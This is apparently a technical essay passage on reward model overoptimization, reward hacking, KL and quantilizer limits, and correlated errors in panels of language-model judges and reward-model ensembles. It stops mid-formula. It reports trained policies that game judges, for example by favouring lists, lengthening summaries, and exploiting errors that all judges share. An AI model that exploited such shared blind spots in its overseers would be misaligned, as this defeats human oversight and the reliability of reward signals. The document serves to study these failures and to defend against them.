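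Some of these defences had looked strong against attacks not designed to beat them. The first had a reported accuracy of 99.74% at telling attacked digits from ordinary ones. When the tester knew the defence, however, all three combinations failed under small distortions. On CIFAR-10, reducing the number of colours raised the average distortion needed from 0.214 to 0.945, which was still hard to see. Smoothing the image gave no improvement, at 0.205, and using both together was not much stronger than reducing the colours alone. Fooling the three joined detectors took little more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone. Later defences fared similarly when the tester knew them.

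Under the product rule, three independent detectors that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%, but only if the attacks were not designed to evade them. For a guided search, the cone model predicts a result close to what He and colleagues found, because three broad checks remove only a few of an attacker's 3,072 dimensions. Their results fit the linear exchange rate, but they don't show how hundreds or thousands of checks would perform.

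### Overoptimization of reward models

Developers of language models use both kinds of search. Best-of-n selection is plain sampling, in which a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to systematically measure overoptimization, in which pushing a proxy score higher lowers true quality.

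Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. Its unit is the nat. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times as probable as it was before. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is

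KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so 1,000 responses give about 5.9 nats and 60,000 give about 10.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means faster initial improvement, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

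The formulas imply that losing the whole gain after the peak takes a far larger increase in responses for best-of-n than in training steps for reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at about 1,400 responses and loses its whole gain at about 200 billion. The reinforcement-learning curve loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times the distance d of its peak. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so this would take only about 2.7 times as many steps. The methods differ because KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses in best-of-n, but can grow faster than logarithmically with training steps in reinforcement learning.

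Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given proxy score, so the two methods are not directly comparable at the same KL. Reinforcement learning's gold score also peaked higher. The exploits that hurt best-of-n can't have been extremely rare, since it found them within 60,000 draws.

Larger proxy reward models were more robust to optimization. In best-of-n selection, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell. Each tenfold increase in size therefore gave a similar improvement. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

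Policy size seemed to matter little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers only two sizes, however, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They also note that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the gold model may differ less from the proxies than human judges would.

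*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't eliminate overoptimization.

### Best-of-n selection since 2025

Gao and colleagues chose their curves by experiment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average true quality under best-of-n selection either moves steadily in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but its theorem also allows quality to improve throughout, to decline throughout, or to dip and then recover. If quality does peak, a developer with true ratings for a sample of responses can use the paper's algorithm to estimate the best n and stop there.

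The reward model's own scores don't show where that peak is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models as n rises from 1 to 405. Each model's scores for its own selections kept rising. The standard model gave its selections the highest scores of the three, but a separate gold model rated those selections lowest.

A reward model's average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a search will find exploits. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case in which the loss from best-of-n selection grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's typical error. For example, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 could come entirely from 3 responses in 10,000, each overrated by 0.58. A test on a few hundred responses would probably miss them, but a search through 10,000 would include at least one about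 95% of the time and could select it. One remedy is pessimism, which means discounting scores that the reward model has little basis for. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this when selecting a response, without retraining the reward model.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related the useful amount of search to the amount of human feedback. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. If a prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant, the average gain is at most

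σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL budget. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further search can't raise this ceiling, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

For best-of-n selection, K is about log n − 1, so the useful n grows in proportion to M. Benefiting from ten times as many candidates therefore takes about ten times as many comparisons. This is much faster growth than the logarithmic rate for checks, because in this model each new comparison gives information about only two responses. The result is about how much true quality a search can gain, so it doesn't rule out using a small number of checks to reject bad candidates.

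Aouad and colleagues tested the role of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. They took the best gold score for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula for that proxy is uncertain. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured the square root. Feedback clearly has diminishing returns over this range, but the experiment didn't directly test whether the best n grows in proportion to M.

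### Limiting the search

If a stronger search can reach rarer exploits, a developer can limit the search instead of adding checks, either by penalizing KL divergence from a trusted policy or by stopping training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the two methods had the same effect on the gold score, which depended only on the policy's KL divergence. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

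The path a policy takes during training can matter as well as how far it moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training in stages, where each stage penalizes distance from the policy that the previous stage produced. In theory, k stages should end at the same policy as a single run with a penalty k times weaker. The proxy scores were similar, but the staged runs reached a significantly higher true reward.

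Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter limit called quantilization, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's actions by the proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting actions as the trusted policy does. With q = 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as probable as it is under the trusted policy, so if harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 100 times the trusted policy's.

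Limits of this kind make exploitable volume matter again, but how much it matters depends on the limit. A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its trusted policy. The table compares it with an optimizer that can use all of the same KL divergence to make exploits more likely. The table assumes that each independent check wrongly accepts 10% of bad responses and, as the worst case, that nearly all the trusted policy's responses are bad.

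| Independent checks | Exploits under the trusted policy | Most that a 4.6-nat KL limit allows | Most that a 1% quantilizer allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in a million | 38% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 18% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 24 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 9% | 1 in 10²² |

With a quantilizer, each added check cuts the maximum frequency of exploits tenfold, so the number of checks needed grows logarithmically with the desired reduction, even if the optimizer is otherwise very capable. With a KL limit, halving that maximum takes about twice as many checks. These are worst cases, and an optimizer might not find the exploits or might use its KL budget on real improvements.

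Quantilization restricts good actions in the same way, so an excellent plan that the trusted policy would produce once in a trillion tries remains almost as unlikely. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 billion times as probable as before. The guarantee is useful only if the trusted policy already carries little risk, because a limit of 100 times a substantial risk offers no protection.

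### Errors with heavy tails

A KL limit works less well if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that how well the limit works depends on the tail of the error distribution. A tail is heavy if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. With a heavy-tailed proxy score, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the trusted policy in KL.

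Suppose the trusted policy's chance of a score above t is e^(−√t), which is a heavy tail. An optimizer can add at least 10 to the average score by producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.26 nats from the trusted policy. It can add the same amount by producing scores above a million in 0.001% of responses, which requires about 0.01 nats. The more extreme the error, the less KL divergence the optimizer needs. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, which is not a heavy tail, both strategies would require about 10 nats.

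The other 99.999% of responses need not improve, so true quality can stay the same while the proxy score rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A KL limit still restricts how often such exploits occur, but not how extreme they are, and a single one could do serious damage.

Choosing only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold has a similar weakness. If the proxy's error is independent of true quality and has a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone, and average quality returns to the trusted policy's level. A quantilizer would still limit the harm in that case but would provide almost no benefit.

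If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent, but they found some evidence that the tails are light. Scores from two open reward models were roughly normal in most tests, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

In the same paper, a direct search looked for text that one of these reward models would overrate. The best example had a probability of about one in 10⁵⁸² under the language model Llama 2-chat. Producing it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. A guided search could therefore reach an exploit that occupies almost no volume, but a modest KL limit would have made the exploit useless. This favours the optimists for current reward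 models, as long as training enforces the limit.

Developers can avoid heavy tails by capping the reward. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 does this automatically, although its exploits can still get the full reward. Another option is to replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails, including the one in the example. Under the order-2 version, producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses requires a divergence of about 22 nats, and producing scores above a million in 0.001% requires about 977.

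In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold scores more closely aligned than KL did. Replacing KL with a Rényi limit also makes independent checks more effective. With the 4.6-nat budget from the table and twelve checks, an order-2 limit allows exploits in at most about one response in 100,000, compared with 18% under KL. Each further check divides that frequency by about three, so the number of checks needed again grows only with the logarithm of the desired reduction in exploits.

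## Whether checks fail independently

With a quantilizer or a Rényi limit, each added check cuts the frequency of exploits by a constant factor, but only if the checks fail independently. If two checks tend to accept the same bad candidates, the second removes fewer of them than its error rate suggests. Since 2025, several studies have measured how much language models' errors overlap. The overlap is large enough that a panel of nine or even 21 judges can be equivalent to only two or three independent ones, though other kinds of checks may do better.

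### Two checks with shared errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study false agreement, which occurs when two judges accept the same false claim. Suppose the first judge wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and higher if they tend to err together. The share of false claims that both accept is

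p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The probability that two judges both accept a false claim is the product of their error rates, plus any extra overlap from correlation between their errors. If each judge wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 3.7%, so adding the second judge reduces the share of false claims accepted by a factor of 2.7 instead of 10.

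### The effective number of checks

A similar calculation works for the average score of a larger panel. Suppose J checks each score a candidate with an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between two checks' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error combines J variances with J(J − 1) covariances:

(1/J²) × [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

The average of n independent errors would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

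n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

This formula for the effective number of checks comes from survey sampling. As J grows, n approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of only 0.1, nine checks are equivalent to five independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 9.2, and the limit is ten.

### Panels of language-model judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer.

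The last column of the table gives the accuracy that a simulation predicted for nine judges who voted independently but had the same error patterns.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

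On MNLI, five judges gave 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. At that correlation, no number of judges would give more than about 2.6. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the outputs more random hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses much as a reward model does, the panel gave 1.99 effective votes.

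The best stable method of combining the votes recovered only 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Choosing judges from different developers also helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers.

A July 2026 panel worked better in practice, although its errors were almost as correlated. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check labels for 12,726 product listings. The average error correlation was 0.36, which made the 21 configurations equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority vote still agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single configuration did better. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%,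 while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. The 95.0% is somewhat inflated because experts reviewed only the cases where the panel disagreed with the original label.

### When every check is wrong at once

The effective number describes the error of an average, but the exploitable volume depends on how often every check accepts the same bad candidate. In Kohli's data, the nine judges had error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI. The product rule, which multiplies these rates, predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 0.004% of items, or one in 25,000. They were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%, which is about 1,300 times as often. That is the rate expected from between two and three independent judges with the same average error rate.

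Judges who are all wrong about an MNLI item may not all accept the same bad candidate, because each item has two wrong labels. Kohli reports that the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so they all chose the same wrong label on the other 29, or 2.9% of the dataset. If bad candidates got past the panel at that rate, an optimizer would need about 35 random tries to find an exploit.

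People also disagree on many of these items. When the most common human answer is debatable, all nine judges can answer sensibly and still be marked wrong. Kohli checked this with the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed. The panel was worth 2.67 votes on those, slightly better but still far from nine. When the simulation grouped items into three levels by how difficult people found them, shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the lost accuracy on MNLI. With ten levels, it explained 13.5%.

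Pairwise correlations between checks don't determine how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any group of three or more. For example, suppose three checks each accept half of all bad candidates, and any two of them both accept a quarter, as independent checks would. If the third check accepts exactly when the first two disagree, no bad candidate passes all three. If it accepts exactly when they agree, a quarter of bad candidates pass all three. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases, and the product rule predicts one eighth.

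Chen also describes a simple way for a panel to look more independent than it is. Suppose all checks fail together on a share π of bad candidates and independently, with probability a, on the rest. The share that passes all J checks is

π + (1 − π)aᴶ

If a fraction π of bad candidates would pass any check, the share that pass every check never falls below π, however many checks there are. If π is 5% and each check has an overall error rate of 32.5%, the correlation between two checks is only 0.11. Nine such checks would give 4.8 effective votes, more than twice as many as Kohli's panel gives, yet 5% of bad candidates would still pass all nine.

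Chen found signs of such a common failure in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicts 2.1%, and one fitted to each pair separately predicts 2.3%. As random subsets of the pool grew from two models to all 67, the ratio of the observed rate to the first statistical model's prediction rose from 1 to 2.5. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems.

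Whether every model failed on the same question depended heavily on the question's format. Chen scored 52 of the models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model got each question right. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one is likely to guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options and asked 79 of the dataset's questions again, every model got the same ten wrong. Adding more models therefore still left some questions that none of them could answer correctly. However, these tests asked models to produce answers, so they don't show that the models would have accepted one another's answers.

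### Similar mistakes in stronger models

Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

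In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They also found that a check can depend on the model it is checking. Nine language-model judges graded written answers from 39 models, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy. An optimizer that resembles its judge may therefore have some of its errors accepted without searching for exploits.

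More accurate checks can let fewer bad candidates through even if their errors become more correlated. If two checks' error rates fall from 20% to 10% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of bad candidates that both accept falls from 8.8% to 5.5%, a reduction of about 38%. Under the product rule, which assumes independence, the share would have fallen from 4% to 1%, a reduction of 75%.

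Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy reduced shared errors more than mixing model families did. They had 15 open models judge fixed claims from five datasets, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Probes shared fewer errors than the models' written verdicts (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but almost entirely because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

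### Ensembles of reward models

Experiments on combining reward models began before these measurements. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues with five proxy reward models. The five shared a pretrained base and training data, and differed only in the random seed for the final stage of training. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R₅:

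- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty

Worst-case scoring comes closest to requiring every check to accept, because the lowest score is above a pass mark only if all five scores are.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, neither the worst-case score nor the uncertainty-weighted score led to overoptimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, though the mean score did with those noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, both conservative scores reduced overoptimization, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the responses.

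Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested where an ensemble's diversity has to come from. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each with five different seeds to make 25 reward models. The 25 models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about responses that one of them had helped to select, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

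Disagreements between reward models made ensembles of them useful. In one summarization task, summaries were selected using either an ensemble or a single reward model, and a larger reward model then compared them with the original model's summaries. The selected summary scored higher 90% of the time when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

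Using an ensemble of reward models did not remove the errors that all its members shared. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and increased copying from the source. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors. Disagreement among the members did not reveal these problems, because they all extrapolated in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

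These ensembles used models of at most a few billion parameters, and Coste and colleagues' encouraging result came from one gold model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports Eisenstein and colleagues' more cautious conclusion. It proves that if n reward models have no bias in common, training against their average approaches the best achievable true reward, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training approaches the policy that is best by the biased standard, and adding more models doesn't correct the bias.

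*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics problems, with several language models jointly judging its answers. Accuracy improved at first, but with more training the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single judge. The model seemed to have found strategies that worked on all the judges. Correlations measured on ordinary answers can therefore understate how often judges fail together when a model is optimized against them, because optimization favours the errors they share.

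### Errors that judges' scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves. In the simplest version of their analysis, each judge's error is a shared part c plus a private part u, and these parts are independent of one another. With J judges,

- the average score has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J
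- the expected disagreement, measured as the spread of the scores around their average, is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The error that all the judges share is called common-mode error. Adding judges doesn't average it out, and it doesn't affect how much they disagree. A panel can therefore disagree a lot and still have a reliable average, or agree closely while misjudging a bad response.

They prove that scores alone can't reveal common-mode error. Suppose every judge gives long answers two points too many. The scores would be the same if long answers really were two points better and the judges made no such error. In general, adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. So no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases, and a developer needs outside evidence or an extra assumption to tell them apart.

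Logic can supply some of that evidence. Gorbett and colleagues gave judges pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two judges both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is false. The rate of such cases is a minimum for the rate of false agreement. But if both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method can't detect the error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, but the minimum proved by contradictions was only 2% to 11%.

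Afrin and Shihab also bound how much an optimizer can gain from the errors that remain. Suppose it draws K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score, and the errors' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Leaving aside any fixed offset for the prompt, the chosen score exceeds the candidate's true quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the average error. Since v equals σ²/n, where n is the effective number of checks, holding this limit constant requires n to grow in proportion to log K. That agrees with the logarithmic rate under the product rule. With correlated errors, however, n can't exceed 1/ρ, so beyond some point adding judges no longer offsets a larger search.

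The table gives the limit in standard deviations of one judge's error, using the correlation of 0.39 from Kohli's MNLI panel as an example.

| Panel | A million candidates | A trillion candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Nine independent judges | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.39 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.39 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Eighteen independent judges would have the same limit for a trillion candidates as nine have for a million. With a correlation of 0.39, the limit for a trillion candidates is higher than nine judges' limit for a million, no matter how many judges are added. The limit still grows slowly with K. It also applies to an optimizer that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors on its new candidates are no larger or more biased than the assumptions allow. Training that steers towards the judges' mistakes breaks that condition,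 and so do heavy-tailed errors.

The experiments were small but fit the theory. In one, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using all four models instead of one to pick the best of 32 responses reduced the overstatement of quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one response generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The true quality of the chosen response improved less.

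Another experiment used school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab compared every possible panel drawn from five judges. On 120 test problems, the full panel picked a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so the panel usually picked a wrong answer even when a correct one was available. None of five other rules for combining scores, including taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, showed a statistically significant improvement over the plain average. The language model got only about 3% of its answers right, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

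Common-mode error is hard to measure even with an outside standard. If the standard is noisy, its noise enters every judge's measured error and looks exactly like an error the judges share. Faulty answer keys and debatable human labels have the same effect, so some of the overlap in the panel studies may come from the labels. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside standards can remove this noise if the standards' errors are unrelated. One can measure the judges' errors against each standard separately and keep only what the two sets of measurements have in common.

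That condition is hard to meet with learned judges. Two held-out judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 with each other on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab recommend standards that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate language-model judge. When they tried this combination on the mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful guarantee, and they estimate that it would take about 100,000.

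### Making checks more independent

An exact verifier, such as a program that runs code against tests or checks a proof, makes different mistakes from a language model that reads the same work. If such a verifier wrongly accepted 10% of bad candidates, and its errors were unrelated to those of Kohli's nine judges, adding it would cut the share of cases on which every check fails from 5.1% to about 0.5%, the tenfold reduction that the product rule predicts. Adding a tenth language model would probably reduce that share far less. But exact verifiers check only what someone has managed to specify. The puzzle verifier, for example, checked the labels but not the rule.

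Evidence about how a candidate came about can also help. In the product-listing study, a program wrote each listing to fit its original label, so the label and the panel had partly different sources of error. An expert reviewed 100 cases in which all 21 judges agreed with that label, and overturned none. On Kohli's MNLI items, which had no such second source, unanimous judges were wrong 9.1% of the time. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the extra evidence, and zero errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

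People's errors appear to be less correlated than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because the same hundred people define the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share isn't counted as an error. Human review is still a useful check on a panel of models, provided people don't make the same mistakes as the models.

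Sending people only the cases on which judges disagree is efficient, but it finds the private errors that averaging would partly remove anyway. It misses common-mode errors, which lie among the cases on which the judges agree. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out likely errors among claims that two models both accepted. On datasets it had trained on, 31% to 48% of the tenth of claims it ranked most likely to be wrong were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. It was much less reliable on new datasets, so it could direct some of the review but couldn't replace a random audit.

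Scarinci and colleagues combined both kinds of review. Experts examined all 1,416 listings on which the panel's vote contradicted the original label, and one expert checked a sample of 400 from the 11,310 on which the two agreed. That expert overturned 12 labels, and at least one judge had dissented in each case. Adjusted for the sampling method, this implies that about 270 wrong labels remain among the 11,310.

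## Whether checking can grow as fast as the optimizer

Expert audits can find errors that every model on a panel shares, but an optimizer produces candidates much faster than experts can review them. To keep pace, developers need ways to strengthen checks without increasing human labour in proportion to the optimizer's effort. Much of the dispute is about how many human judgements a check needs.

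### The size of one robust check

A robust check gives similar scores to similar candidates. One measure of this is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in the score per unit of ℓ2 distance between two inputs. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower limit on L for any model that memorizes noisy training labels. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

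L ≥ √(nd/p)

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, and p is the number of adjustable parameters. About n parameters are enough to memorize n labels, but keeping L near 1 takes at least about n·d.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 values each, so n·d is about 154 million. By this formula, a network with 50,000 parameters that memorized the labels would have an L of at least 55. For ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters, the minimum is about 3.7.

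The proof uses concentration of measure. In high dimensions, a function with a small L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match the random errors in n labels. For any single function, the chance of a match falls roughly as exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

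By the same rule, a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons, with candidates that vary in 10,000 dimensions, would need about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Doubling the number of dimensions would only double that figure. A stronger optimizer would require more parameters only if the candidates to be checked were longer or more varied.

The law only gives a minimum, though, and a network that meets it can still be fragile. The law also doesn't apply to a check that doesn't memorize its noisy labels, such as the robust linear classifier in Nakkiran's task with black and white images. Because Prescott and colleagues found little concentration in standard image sets, the d that matters for real data may be much smaller than the number of input values.

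### How many labels a repair takes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers can repair a reward model while a policy trains against it. When the policy finds an exploit, people rate the resulting responses badly, and the developers retrain the reward model on those ratings. FAR.AI warned in its essay on vulnerable helper systems that a policy might find exploits faster than people could correct them. One reply is that poor robustness is then just poor sample efficiency, because the reward model needs more labelled exploits before it stops failing.

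On this optimistic view, a reward model has to score accurately only the responses the current policy produces. Each batch of ratings makes it safe to optimize a little further, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves between batches. Larger models tend to learn from fewer labels, so each repair should take less labeling as models improve. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix reward models that fail early and often.

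Pessimists can accept this reasoning about repairs and still expect them to require too many examples, because the number needed can vary by much more than a constant factor. Suppose 30 stylistic tricks each raise a reward model's score, and a response can use any combination of them. A reward model that learns to discount each trick separately might need about 30 well-chosen examples. One that had to see every combination would need about a billion, and developers might as well have people rate the policy's responses directly. Adversarial training of image classifiers has made attacks harder without stopping them, and pessimists see no reason why the less deliberate repairs made during ordinary training would work better.

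The two sides also disagree about how much training future systems will need. If training mostly brings out skills a model already has, a modest number of ratings may be enough. If training has to teach skills beyond human level, it will take many more steps, which gives the policy more chances to exploit the reward model between ratings. People may also be unable to judge the results, and a rater who answers "I don't know" provides no correction.

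An experiment could measure how many extra ratings weak robustness requires. Developers would train a policy until it exploited the reward model, collect ratings of the exploit, return the policy to its earlier state, and train it again on the repaired reward model. They would then compare the number of ratings used with the number used in ordinary training to see how many more it takes to avoid ever rewarding the wrong behaviour.

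Developers can also search for exploits deliberately. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. Adding these responses to the training data as bad examples made the reward model harder to exploit. The method needs fewer human ratings because it treats disagreement between the reward models as a sign of a bad response, but it therefore misses errors that the models share.

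### What audits add

A policy gets a score for every response it writes, but the scores don't show which accepted responses are bad. Moya and colleagues worked out when this makes hacking grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which to change a model's parameters to increase the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected responses fastest. If q is the hacked share of accepted responses, training increases q exactly when

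(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

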